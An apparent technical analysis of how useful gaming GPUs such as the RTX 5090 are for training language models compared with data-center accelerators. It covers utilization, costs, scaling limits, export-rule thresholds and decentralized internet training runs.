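Model FLOP per token are again about 6 per parameter, excluding recomputation. MFU differs from the "GPU utilization" that monitoring tools display, which is the share of time a chip is busy with any work. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that GPU utilization can stay high while MFU drops if the chip spends its time moving data.

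### From MFU to relative usefulness

Rearranging the formula gives a group's training speed:

tokens per second = MFU × total peak FLOP/s / model FLOP per token

If a group of gaming cards and a group of data-center accelerators have the same total peak FLOP/s and train the same model, their training speeds differ only because of MFU. The gaming cards' relative usefulness is therefore their MFU divided by the accelerators' MFU. At a ratio of 0.5, the gaming cards would train half as fast.

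*Asuka-FM* (2026), a paper on training image generators cheaply, compares a single RTX 4090 with a single A40, an older data-center card with 48 GB of graphics memory, on the same model and software. One training step took 308 milliseconds on the RTX 4090 and 608 on the A40. The RTX 4090 sustained 84.2 TFLOP/s, an MFU of 51 percent. The paper gives 27 percent for the A40, but that figure is calculated from the RTX 4090's peak of 165.2 TFLOP/s. With the A40's own BF16 peak of about 150 TFLOP/s, its MFU is 30 percent. At equal peak, the RTX 4090 is therefore 1.7 times as useful for this task (51 / 30).

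That ratio uses the RTX 4090's peak for training with 32-bit running totals. US export rules use the card's higher peak with 16-bit totals, and against that peak its MFU is 25 percent. The A40's peak is the same in both cases, so at equal total processing performance (TPP) the ratio falls to 0.86, which makes the RTX 4090 less useful than the A40 instead of more useful.

The advertised peak can also be higher than any program can reach. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a project that filtered dangerous material out of language models' training data, measured 558 TFLOP/s per H100. That is 56 percent of the advertised BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s, but 70 percent of 794.5 TFLOP/s, which an engineering handbook lists as the most an H100 achieves in matrix multiplication. The RTX 4090 slightly exceeded its advertised peak in Schultheis and Alistarh's test. The achievable peak is the better denominator for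 judging software, but the advertised peak is better for judging a legal threshold, because throughput that a chip can't reach in practice still counts toward the limit.

### The Puro-2B run

The largest well-documented training run on gaming cards is Puro-2B, reported in August 2026 by Luo and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Pengcheng Laboratory, who wanted a recipe that a small laboratory could afford. The model has the same 28-layer design as Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, but it has about 2 billion parameters because it uses separate weights for reading tokens and predicting them. The team began with 24 RTX 5090s in three servers and continued with 96.

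| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090s | 24 | 96 |
| Training tokens | 439 billion | 960 billion |
| Running time | 10.4 days | 7.2 days |
| GPU-hours | 6,009 | 16,505 |
| Cost | $1,840 | $5,050 |
| Tokens per second per card | 20,300 | 16,200 |
| Median TFLOP/s per card | 238 | 192 |
| MFU | 73% | 59% |

The token speeds and the 59 percent are calculated from the other figures and provide a check on the reported TFLOP/s. In the first phase, 238 TFLOP/s at 20,300 tokens per second is 11.7 billion FLOP per token. The model's design gives almost the same total, with about 8.5 billion FLOP in the layers' weight matrices, 1.9 billion in the final layer and 1.4 billion in attention.

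The MFU depends heavily on how Luo and colleagues define the peak of a run that mixes number formats. The cards did 72 percent of the arithmetic in FP8, where the peak is 419 TFLOP/s, and 28 percent in BF16, where it is 209.5. A card running at peak speed in both formats would average 1 / (0.72 / 419 + 0.28 / 209.5) = 327 TFLOP/s.

| Peak used as the denominator | TFLOP/s per card | MFU, 24 cards | MFU, 96 cards |
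|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 209.5 | 114% | 92% |
| Mix of FP8 and BF16 | 327 | 73% | 59% |
| FP8 | 419 | 57% | 46% |
| Mix of FP8 and BF16 at the doubled rates that TPP implies | 655 | 36% | 29% |

*CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of AI infrastructure, always calculates MFU against the BF16 peak. By that method, Puro-2B's first phase had an MFU above 100 percent, but only because most of the arithmetic ran in a faster format. MFU against the mixed peak best measures how busy the cards were. The last row is the relevant one for a rule based on TPP, which would count nearly three times the arithmetic each card contributed.

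### Why utilization fell on 96 cards

Training on four times as many cards was only 3.2 times as fast. The batch stayed at 1,536 passages, so each card had a quarter as much work per step, while some of the overhead stayed the same. Luo and colleagues divided the model into four pipeline stages instead of two to limit the growing share of time spent on gradient exchange. This leaves each card with fewer gradients to exchange but creates more waiting within the pipeline.

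Each copy of the model processed 64 micro-batches per step in the first phase, which used two pipeline stages, and 32 in the second, which used four. According to the formula given earlier, filling and emptying the pipeline lengthened a step by about 1.6 percent in the first phase and 9 percent in the second. Four stages were also harder to balance than two. The final layer runs in BF16 and takes about as long as nine ordinary layers, so the slowest stage had about 10 percent more work than the average with four stages and 3 percent more with two. Together with the earlier estimates for gradient exchange, these effects account for nearly all of the slowdown.

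About 20 H100s would match the peak of the 96 cards. Each could hold the whole 2-billion-parameter model, which takes 32 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, so they would need no pipeline. Part of the fall from 73 to 59 percent therefore came from dividing the work among many small cards. A larger batch would have reduced the fall, but beyond some point larger batches make training less efficient per token.

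Using more cards in the second phase lowered utilization but shortened the phase. At the first phase's speed per card, 24 cards would have needed about 13,100 GPU-hours for the second phase instead of 16,505, but would have taken 23 days instead of seven.

The resulting model is useful for its size, averaging 57.8 percent across 15 tests of mathematics, programming, reasoning and knowledge, compared with 55.1 for Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B and 60.7 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. A model from a shorter run, which took 14,262 GPU-hours and cost about $4,400, also beat Qwen2-1.5B.

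### The cost per unit of arithmetic

The complete final training run used 22,514 GPU-hours, which Luo and colleagues price at $6,891. The price excludes data preparation, trial runs, failed runs, evaluation and staff, so it's the cost of repeating the training with a known recipe rather than of developing the model.

Luo and colleagues also calculate that an RTX 5090 provides about 2.7 times as much peak arithmetic per dollar as an H200. The calculation is correct for the prices they use, but the RTX 5090's $0.31 per hour is their own cost estimate, while the H200's $4.00 is a public rental rate. They had no public rate for the RTX 5090 because NVIDIA's license terms restrict its use in data centers, although some private providers confirmed similar prices to them.

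The RTX 5090's advantage drops from 2.7 to 2.2 when it is compared with an H100 instead of an H200. The H100 has the same peak, and Luo and colleagues put its rental rate at $3.25 per hour.

Comparing ownership costs for both chips could reverse the result. An H100 has 4.7 times the RTX 5090's BF16 peak, so it provides more peak arithmetic per dollar if it costs less than about $1.45 per hour, or $63,000 over five years. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), a study of what universities can train on their own hardware, prices a machine with four H100s at $130,000, or $32,500 per chip. Running a 700-watt chip for five years adds roughly $3,000 at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. At those prices, the H100 would provide almost 1.8 times as much peak arithmetic per dollar as the RTX 5090.

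That comparison is also uneven. The H100 price is from 2024 and excludes the building and the network between servers. Luo and colleagues' hourly rate adds up to $13,400 per RTX 5090 over five years, so it must cover much more than the card. Their choice of hardware also reflected what they could get in China, where they say policy and cost put the newest generation of accelerators out of reach.

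Rental prices for both types of hardware give a result in between. At the hourly prices given earlier for the RoundPipe servers, which Luo, Gao and colleagues put on a common basis, the RTX 4090 server had 1.9 times as much peak BF16 arithmetic per dollar as the A800 server. Gaming cards are therefore probably cheaper to rent for the same peak FLOP/s, but the figure of 2.7 is too uncertain to apply generally.

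### Runs on data-center accelerators

MFU varies widely among data-center runs, even on the same chip. *Mecellem Models* (2026) describes further training of Qwen3 models on Turkish text, using a supercomputer in Barcelona. The H100s had a median MFU of about 20 percent when training the 1.7-billion-parameter model, roughly a third of the figure in *Deep Ignorance*.

This model has nearly the same design as Puro-2B, so their training speeds can be compared. In the fastest phase, 400 H100s processed 7.35 million tokens per second, or 18,400 per chip. In the Puro-2B run, each RTX 5090 processed 20,300 tokens per second in a group of 24 cards and 16,200 in a group of 96. The RTX 5090 was therefore about as fast as the H100, despite having about a fifth of its BF16 peak. An accelerator can perform this badly when the work doesn't suit the size of the group. The 400 H100s had the combined peak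 of almost 1,900 RTX 5090s, a great deal of hardware for such a small model. Puro-2B also gained speed from FP8.

YuLan-Mini, a Chinese model with 2.4 billion parameters, is closer in size. Luo and colleagues report that its developers trained it on 48 A800s at an MFU of 51.6 percent.

Data on much larger models comes mostly from AI companies. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 gives an MFU of 43 percent for its 405-billion-parameter model on 8,192 H100s and 41 percent on 16,384. According to DeepSeek's technical report, training V3 took 180,000 H800-hours per trillion tokens. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives about 343 TFLOP/s per chip, or 35 percent of the BF16 peak.

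| Run | Hardware | Parameters | Number format | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puro-2B, first phase | 24 RTX 5090s | 2 billion | FP8 and BF16 | 73% |
| Puro-2B, second phase | 96 RTX 5090s | 2 billion | FP8 and BF16 | 59% |
| LLMQ speed test | 1 RTX 4090 | 7 billion | BF16 | 71% |
| LLMQ speed test | 4 RTX 4090s | 32 billion | BF16 | 65% |
| YuLan-Mini | 48 A800s | 2.4 billion | BF16 | 52% |
| *Deep Ignorance* | H100s | 6.9 billion | BF16 | 56% |
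| *Mecellem Models* | Up to 400 H100s | 1.7 billion | BF16 | 20% |
| *Mecellem Models* | H100s | 4 billion | BF16 | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 H100s | 405 billion | BF16 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s | 671 billion, 37 billion active | FP8, compared with the BF16 peak | 35% |

If the H100s in *Deep Ignorance* represent a well-run accelerator group, the Puro-2B results give a usefulness ratio of 1.3 on 24 cards and 1.05 on 96. At equal TPP, the ratios are 0.65 and 0.52. For training a small model, RTX 5090s can thus be about as useful as H100s of equal training peak, but only about half to two-thirds as useful as H100s of equal TPP.

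These ratios combine results from different models, batches and programs. The difference in number format probably puts the gaming cards at a disadvantage, because FP8 tends to lower MFU, as it did in Schultheis and Alistarh's tests.

The RTX 5090 does have one advantage over the H800 in FP8 training, because it is newer. Both Puro-2B and DeepSeek-V3 used a separate scale for each small group of values. The H800's Tensor Cores have to pass partial results to the ordinary cores for rescaling, which *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes as a large overhead. The RTX 5090's Blackwell Tensor Cores apply such scales themselves. Blackwell data-center accelerators can also do this, so the RTX 5090 has no such advantage over them.

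Newer accelerators don't always reach high utilization. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21 percent for pretraining on B300s, data-center accelerators with a BF16 peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s. Including the slow periods after restarts reduces the average to 18 percent. Puro-2B's figures are medians during training, and its GPU-hours count only active training time, so neither shows how much time a gaming-card cluster loses to failures.

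The table has no gaming-card run with a frontier-size model or with thousands of cards. The largest group has 96 cards and trained Puro-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model. The 32-billion-parameter result comes from a speed test on four cards. Llama 3 had more than 200 times as many parameters as Puro-2B, and its H100s had the same combined peak FLOP/s as about 77,000 RTX 5090s. Extrapolating from 96 cards to that size would require assumptions about memory, networks and batch size that no measurement in the table supports. Luo and colleagues do not make this extrapolation. They say that a larger model or cluster would need a new design for communication and memory, and that the RTX 5090's memory capacity could become the bottleneck.

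### The 2023 benchmark and better software

Gaming cards performed far worse in an earlier comparison, *Dissecting the Runtime Performance of the Training, Fine-tuning, and Inference of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023). It tested three eight-GPU servers on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The table gives the highest speed for the 7-billion-parameter version without 4-bit compression. The MFU column is calculated from these speeds using the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

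| Eight-GPU server | Tokens per second | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| A800, NVLink | 27,937 | 45% |
| RTX 4090, PCIe | 3,595 | 11% |
| RTX 3090, NVLink | 1,455 | 10% |
| RTX 3090, PCIe only | 1,244 | 9% |

The RTX 4090 server had 53 percent of the A800 server's peak FLOP/s but 13 percent of its speed, for a usefulness ratio of about 0.24. The RTX 3090, an older gaming card that supports NVLink, gained 17 percent from using it. Even with NVLink, its MFU was no higher than the RTX 4090's, so the slow link between cards wasn't the only problem.

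The gaming cards' smaller memory caused much of the difference. An A800 could hold enough of the model to process large batches without moving data to the host computer. The gaming cards had 24 GB each and could run the model only with sharding or offloading, so they had to fetch weights repeatedly over slow connections. In one set of tests, where each card processed one 350-token passage at a time, the RTX 4090 server processed only 129 tokens per second with the weights sharded. By the calculation used for MegaTrain, to keep its arithmetic units busy, an RTX 4090 needs to process about 5,200 tokens each time the weights are transferred from host memory. Recomputation and offloading freed enough memory for larger batches, which raised the server's speed to 3,595 tokens per second.

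A test with weights compressed to 4 bits supports this explanation. Compression reduced both the memory the model needed and the data the cards had to move. The RTX 4090s then reached at most 14,787 tokens per second and the A800s 27,902. This made the RTX 4090s 53 percent as fast, matching the ratio of their peak FLOP/s. Zhang and colleagues warn that this method may keep the model from learning properly, so the test is better evidence about the cause of the slowdown than about practical training.

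Newer software has made the RTX 4090 much faster at training. In 2025, four RTX 4090s running LLMQ trained a 7-billion-parameter model at 10,900 tokens per second, three times the speed of eight RTX 4090s training a similar model in the 2023 benchmark. An RTX 4090 server running RoundPipe reached at least 76 percent of the speed of existing programs on an A800 server, compared with 13 percent in 2023.

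Part of the improvement comes from moving less data between cards, because RoundPipe avoids exchanging weights between them. DeepSpeed, the sharding program that Zhang and colleagues used, does exchange weights. Luo, Gao and colleagues cite an earlier measurement in which it spent about 70 percent of its training time on communication on servers with gaming cards.

New programs also choose more carefully which activations to store and which to recompute. Luo, Gao and colleagues report that recomputing a layer's activations on an RTX 4090 is 2.4 to 5.8 times as fast as loading them from host memory. Updating the weights on the CPU can also be slow, taking 9.6 seconds per step for a 32-billion-parameter model in one earlier system. RoundPipe hides that time by delaying the updates.

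Software written for data centers has also become more useful on gaming cards. Luo and colleagues built their system on Megatron Core, NVIDIA's library for training large models, which already supported FP8 with separate scales for small groups of values. They still had to replace its standard method of dividing the optimizer's data, which put too much on some cards. Their method spread the data more evenly, so the training state fit in 32 GB per card. They also placed cards that share a pipeline close together within a server, whereas the library's default layout is designed for servers with fast links between all the cards.

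## Runs that need thousands of cards

Luo and colleagues measured 192 TFLOP/s per card on 96 RTX 5090s. At that speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, about 60 times as large as Puro-2B's, would take about 165 card-years, or 60 days on 1,000 cards. With 20 tokens per parameter, it would train a model with about 91 billion parameters. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 30,000 times as large as Puro-2B's, would take about 300 days on 100,000 cards and train a model with about 2 trillion parameters at the same token ratio.

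Both times are correct only if a card in a group of 100,000 works as fast as a card in a group of 96. The slowdown in the Puro-2B run is a poor guide to how larger models would scale, because the team divided the same small model among more cards, and a larger model gives each card more to do. With Puro-2B's 6.3 million tokens per step, a 91-billion-parameter model would keep 1,000 cards busy for 18 seconds per step, compared with 4 seconds in the later phase of Puro-2B. Cards slow down when their number grows faster than the number of tokens they can usefully process in one step.

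### Limits on batch size

A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but the benefit runs out. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, describe this with a formula from earlier work at OpenAI:

improvement per step = largest possible improvement / (1 + noise scale / batch size)

If the batch is much smaller than the noise scale, doubling the batch nearly doubles the improvement from each step. If the two are equal, a step achieves half of the possible improvement, and doubling the batch raises that to two-thirds, so the cards do twice the arithmetic for a third more progress. The batch size that equals the noise scale is called the critical batch size, and it rises as the model improves.

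Nobody has published a reliable rule for how fast the batch size rises with training compute. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows with the sixth root of compute, which gives about 5 million tokens for the 10²⁴ FLOP run and 14 million for the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a shorter account of the same analysis, also includes a steeper rule that gives 10 and 44 million. DeepSeek used up to 63 million tokens per step for V3, more than either rule suggests.

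The batch size limits how many cards can work in pipelines. Suppose *K* cards form pipelines of *p* stages, and a step has *S* passages, processed one at a time. There are *K* / *p* copies of the model, so each copy gets *S* × *p* / *K* micro-batches. By the formula given earlier for pipeline waiting, the step becomes longer by this fraction:

(*p* − 1) / *p* × *K* / *S*

For a long pipeline, this loss is close to *K* / *S*, the number of cards divided by the number of passages. With Puro-2B's 1,536 passages per step, 1,000 RTX 5090s would lose up to 65 percent, while the 212 H100s that match their peak would lose at most 14 percent. The loss depends on the number of chips, not their speed, so it is larger for slow chips because more of them are needed to reach the same peak.

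Better schedules can remove nearly all of this waiting if each copy has about twice as many micro-batches as pipeline stages, or two passages per card. With 1,000 cards, that is 8 million tokens per step, a plausible batch for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. With 100,000 cards, it is 820 million tokens, far more than any of the estimates above. To keep the batch smaller, groups of cards would have to work on the same passage in the same layer, usually through tensor parallelism. The table gives the approximate size of these groups for the 5 × 10²⁶ run.

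| Tokens per step | RTX 5090s sharing each layer, of 100,000 | H100s sharing each layer, of 21,200 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 57 | 12 |
| 44 million | 19 | 4 |
| 63 million | 13 | 3 |

With the two larger batches, each group of H100s fits inside one server and communicates over NVLink, while each group of RTX 5090s spans two or three servers. If the 2-trillion-parameter model has 120 layers, its hidden size is about 38,000. A model this wide needs less traffic per unit of arithmetic than the 70-billion-parameter model discussed earlier. Even so, if none of the tensor-parallel traffic overlapped with arithmetic, it would take up about 59 percent of the time on 24 RTX 5090s in three servers, compared with about 5 percent on four H100s.

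Memory capacity leads to the same problem. One layer of this model has 17 billion parameters, so its 16-bit weights and gradients take 68 GB, even with the optimizer's data spread over other cards. That fits on one H100 but needs three RTX 5090s. A layer in a mixture-of-experts model can be divided in more ways, but the cards then have to send tokens to each other.

The 60-day estimate for 1,000 cards seems achievable with good software and a somewhat larger batch than Puro-2B's. The 300-day estimate for 100,000 cards is much too optimistic for a program that processes whole passages and uses today's links.

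### Which data-movement limits come first

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated how large a three-month training run can get before data movement pushes utilization below 80 percent of what a single GPU can sustain. Their simulator tries every combination of data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism and picks the fastest. For ordinary models, they put the limit at about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP on A100s and 2 × 10²⁸ on H100s. The H100's limit is lower because its arithmetic speed improved more from the A100 than its memory and network bandwidth did.

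They didn't simulate gaming cards, but they also derived a simpler formula that can be applied to them. For a fixed batch size, number of layers and running time, the largest efficient run is proportional to:

*B*⁴ × *M*² / *C*⁴

*B* is a server's network bandwidth, *M* its total memory bandwidth and *C* its peak FLOP/s. The exponents are high because, with a slower network, each server must take a larger piece of every weight matrix. Fewer servers can then share a model, and the compute needed to train a model grows with the square of its size.

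For Luo and colleagues' servers, which have eight RTX 5090s and one 50 GB/s network connection, the formula gives a limit of about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months. That is roughly a thirtieth of the limit for H100 servers with a connection for every chip. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph got 10²⁷ FLOP for the nearest case they calculated, an older server with eight V100s and the same network bandwidth.

Network bandwidth is therefore the first limit that gaming cards reach, and buying more hardware can partly relieve it. A second network adapter in every server would, in theory, raise the formula's result sixteenfold, but the PCIe links inside the server would then become the tighter limit. If every card could exchange data with every other at the 27 GB/s measured within one server, the formula would give about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, still well below the H100's limit.

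Memory bandwidth is less of a problem. To keep its arithmetic units busy, an H100 server has to process about 590 tokens at a time for each piece of a weight matrix it reads. An RTX 5090 server needs about 230, because its arithmetic is slower relative to its memory.

Latency sets a different kind of limit, one that extra hardware can't overcome. A larger model needs more training steps, so each step has to be shorter if the run is to finish on time. Eventually a step would be shorter than the delay of passing data through all the layers and back. Epoch AI writes the condition as:

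parameters ≤ running time × batch size / (80 × layers × delay per layer operation)

A three-month run with 9 microseconds of delay, 120 layers and 4 million tokens per step has a limit of about 400 trillion parameters, or 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. RTX 5090s with NVIDIA's standard drivers have a longer delay of 14.3 microseconds per transfer. An eight-card all-reduce then takes about 200 microseconds, which lowers the limit to around 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, still 80 times the size of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run.

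By these formulas, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months would be close to the bandwidth limit and would take about 330,000 RTX 5090s. Over 300 days the limit is about eleven times higher, so 100,000 cards would be well within it. This is more favorable than the estimate for whole passages because Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a program can cut passages into small pieces and transfer nearly all data while the cards are computing. They also ignore hardware failures. They describe their assumptions as optimistic and their limits as accurate only to within a factor of ten or a hundred. The comparison between chips should be more reliable than the limits, since the same assumptions apply to both chips.

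### Matching 1,000 H100s

Matching the peak BF16 throughput of 1,000 H100s takes about 4,700 RTX 5090s. At eight cards per server, that means about 590 servers instead of 125, each with its own processors, main memory, power supplies and network adapter.

The cards alone have a combined power rating of 2.7 megawatts, compared with 0.7 for the H100s. The difference in energy for the same training work may be smaller than this almost fourfold difference in power. At their measured training speeds and rated power, the RTX 5090s in the 96-card run did 0.33 TFLOP per joule and DeepSeek's H800s did 0.49, so the RTX 5090s used about one and a half times as much energy per operation. However, their workload was easier, because Puro-2B is far smaller than DeepSeek-V3.

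If every H100 has its own network connection, the 590 RTX 5090 servers need 1,000 adapters, rather than one each, to match the H100s' total bandwidth. Giving every RTX 5090 its own connection takes 4,700 adapters, along with more switches and cables. The adapter's position also matters. In Luo and colleagues' servers, it is attached to one of the two CPUs, so half of the cards can reach it only through the other CPU. Luo and colleagues expect that an adapter on each CPU would help.

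More parts also mean more failures, and in ordinary synchronized training one failed card stops the whole run. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, 1,000 H100s would have an interruption about every two days, 4,700 RTX 5090s every 11 hours, and 100,000 RTX 5090s every half hour. If each interruption wasted ten minutes, the 100,000 RTX 5090s would lose about a third of their time.

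The true failure rate for gaming cards could be higher. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that people generally expect data-center GPUs to be more stable, but published failure rates for large groups of RTX 5090s are hard to find.

Memory errors are one reason for that expectation. Data-center accelerators have error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so that the chip can repair a single flipped bit and detect some larger errors. The RTX 5090 has some protection because it uses GDDR7, whose standard includes error correction inside each memory chip. But NVIDIA advertises error-correcting memory for the RTX PRO 6000 and not for the RTX 5090.

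Training tolerates a good deal of noise, but a single flipped bit can cause an error too large to ignore. In BF16, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. If that number is part of a gradient, the next all-reduce spreads it to every card. Programs can catch such values by checking gradients before each update. Smaller errors are harder to notice, and evidence is lacking on how often gaming cards produce them during long runs.

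Cooling also differs. Most RTX 5090s have their own fans and release much of their heat into the computer's case, which works for one card at a desk. Server accelerators usually have plain heat sinks, and the server's fans or a liquid loop carry the heat away. Eight RTX 5090s release up to 4.6 kilowatts of heat, so a dense server needs strong airflow and cards with suitable coolers. The Puro-2B run shows that this can be done with twelve servers.

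NVIDIA's license for its GeForce drivers has prohibited data-center use since late 2017, except for blockchain processing. The restriction covers the software, not the cards. Luo and colleagues say the license keeps them from publishing how they enabled direct transfer between the cards and the network adapter, so other teams would have to work that out themselves or accept slower communication between servers. The license can deter a large company that depends on NVIDIA, but it doesn't physically prevent anyone from building such a cluster.

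### Training over the internet

Most gaming cards are in homes and offices, so the largest possible pool of them is reachable only over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between a large company training a model across several of its own data centers and many people contributing computers to a shared run over ordinary internet connections. Only the second is likely to involve many gaming cards.

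Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (Jaime Sevilla, 2025) takes 60 megabits per second as a typical home upload speed. The network connection of each server in the Puro-2B cluster is about 6,700 times as fast. At the home speed, exchanging 32-bit gradients for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 with ordinary data parallelism would take about eight days per step. DeepSeek-V3's full training run had about 235,000 steps, which would take around 5,000 years at that rate.

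DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, makes these exchanges much rarer. Every participant, or node, starts with the same copy of the model, trains it alone on its own data for up to 500 steps, and then calculates how much its weights have changed. The nodes average these changes, apply the average to the shared model, and begin again from the new weights. Exchanging every 500 steps instead of after every step cuts traffic by a factor of 500.

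For example, suppose people train a 2-billion-parameter model at home on single RTX 5090s. If each card processes 131,000 tokens per step at the speed of Puro-2B's first phase, a step takes 6.5 seconds. Ordinary training would then require sending and receiving 32-bit gradients after every step, which would take 36 minutes at 60 megabits per second. With DiLoCo, each card would train for 54 minutes between exchanges. Using 8-bit numbers would cut each exchange to 9 minutes, or 14 percent of the total time.

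### The cost in model quality

DiLoCo achieves less with the same compute than ordinary training does, because the copies diverge between exchanges and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. Sevilla cites experiments in which going from one node to eight had the same effect on quality as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase in nodes raised the compute needed by another factor of 1.5, 1,000 nodes would need 3.8 times as much compute as a single data center for the same result, and 10,000 nodes would need 6 times as much. A thousand homes with one RTX 5090 each would then be equivalent to about 260 of the cards in one place.

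That estimate extrapolates from measurements on a small number of nodes to 10,000, and Sevilla calls the extrapolation naive. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), which proposes a limit on cluster memory, also relies on a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to larger networks.

Newer methods try to reduce both the traffic and the loss of quality:

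- Quantization sends each number with fewer bits. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts traffic to a quarter, and going to 4 bits cuts it to an eighth.
- Sparsification sends only some of the changes, such as the largest ones. The node usually stores what it left out and adds it to a later message, so the information arrives late instead of getting lost.
- Streaming DiLoCo exchanges different parts of the model at different times, while training continues. Together with 4-bit numbers and infrequent exchanges, this reduces the bandwidth a node needs by about 100 times compared with ordinary data parallelism.
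- Thérien, Huang and colleagues, in *MuLoCo*, use Muon, a newer optimizer, for the steps between exchanges. They call the drop in performance with more workers DiLoCo's biggest problem.

All of these methods still require every node to hold a full copy of the model. At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 2 billion parameters fills all 32 GB of an RTX 5090, so the example above also needs a more compact optimizer or some offloading. A server could hold at most 16 billion parameters with eight RTX 5090s and 40 billion with eight H100s.

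Pipeline parallelism over the internet gets around this by giving each node only a few layers, but sending activations between nodes is slow. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model on eight RTX 5090s, each card takes about one second to do its arithmetic for a passage and sends 134 MB to its neighbors, which would take 18 seconds over a 60-megabit-per-second connection. Pluralis Research, a company that works on this approach, restricts the activations to a small set of possible directions, so the nodes can send up to 100 times less data and the transfer could take as little as 0.18 seconds. Wider models also help, as they do with tensor parallelism.

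Reinforcement learning works better over the internet than pretraining does. Separate nodes can generate answers with a slightly outdated copy of the model, often two to five updates old, while other machines do the training. The answers are text, so they upload quickly, but the nodes also have to download new weights. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the weights are about 64 GB and take 17 minutes to download at 500 megabits per second. A round of answers takes about as long to generate, so a node could download the next version while it works. Gaming cards are also relatively good at generating text because of their memory bandwidth.

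### The largest internet runs

In December 2025, Sevilla listed INTELLECT-1, Protocol Model 8B and Consilience 40B as the largest pretraining runs done over the internet. They used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1,000 times less than xAI's Grok 4, released that year. Puro-2B used even less, 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, on 96 cards in one place.

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. Its nodes used DiLoCo, exchanging data as 8-bit numbers every 100 steps. They typically trained for 38 minutes, then exchanged data for 7. Sevilla judges from test results that INTELLECT-1 is about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from around the same time that used similar compute. Training with DiLoCo therefore seems to have reduced quality only modestly, but the run used few nodes, and they were H100 servers rather than machines with consumer cards.

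Consilience, from Nous Research, has 40 billion parameters, so a full copy needs 640 GB at 16 bytes per parameter. When Sevilla wrote, Covenant AI was training a 72-billion-parameter model on its Templar network. A full copy of that model needs about 1,150 GB, the full memory of 36 RTX 5090s. Participants in runs like these need something close to a data-center server, even though they communicate over the internet.

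Gaming cards matter more in Pluralis's work. Pluralis trained Protocol Model 8B with its compressed form of pipeline parallelism. It then trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on a network of volunteers' machines, in a run called Node-0. Anyone with a 16 GB card could join Node-0, and many gaming cards have that much memory. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin describes software for a network that is open to anyone and has to cope with mixed hardware, low bandwidth and nodes that drop out. It is unclear how much of the arithmetic gaming cards did, so Node-0 shows that they can take part in such a run but not how they compare with data-center chips.

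The largest reinforcement learning run conducted over the internet was Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2. More than 800 nodes generated answers for a 32-billion-parameter model, using four times as much compute as the machines that did the training. The run started from an existing model, QwQ-32B, so most of the model's abilities came from earlier training in data centers.

### How far internet training could grow

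Sevilla thinks bandwidth won't stop much larger runs. He estimates that if INTELLECT-1 had sent 4-bit numbers and only a quarter of the weight changes, it could have trained a model eight times as large over the same connections. Training compute grows with the square of model size, so that run could have used 64 times as much. Exchanging data while training continues could add another factor of four. The table compares these estimates with the finished runs.

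| Run | FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Puro-2B, 96 RTX 5090s in one cluster | 1.7 × 10²² | Completed |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | Completed |
| Largest internet pretraining by December 2025 | up to 6 × 10²³ | Completed |
| INTELLECT-1's approach with more compression | 4 × 10²⁴ | Calculated |
| The same, with exchanges overlapping training | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Calculated |
| 100 days on a network as fast as Folding@home | 2 × 10²⁵ | Comparison with another project |
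| A network with as much hardware, by value, as Bitcoin | 3 × 10²⁷ | Comparison with another project |

The two calculated rows combine methods that developers have mostly tested separately or on smaller models. Sevilla expects some of them to fail at scale, but thinks there are enough alternatives that this won't matter much. He also regards unreliable nodes and dishonest participants as engineering problems with workable solutions.

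He is less sure that anyone could gather enough hardware. Templar, the largest active network he found, was doing about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Matching that would take about 4,700 RTX 5090s at the per-card speed of the 96-card Puro-2B run. The largest data centers could manage about 300 times as much.

Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate proteins on their own computers, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak. About 12,700 RTX 5090s running at Puro-2B's speed would match that. Folding@home is good evidence that many people will donate computing time, but its computers work almost independently, while training nodes have to keep exchanging data. The Bitcoin comparison is weaker because Bitcoin's specialized chips can't train a model. It shows only that a decentralized network can attract about $30 billion of hardware if it pays participants.

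Internet training runs have grown about 20-fold per year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for the largest data-center runs. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years, around 2031. Sevilla estimates that it has room to grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000 and says the current pace could last three to six years. At 20-fold growth per year, however, it would reach those limits in about 1.3 to 2.8 years. For growth to continue until 2031, it would have to slow down, or networks would have to become larger than his two comparisons suggest.

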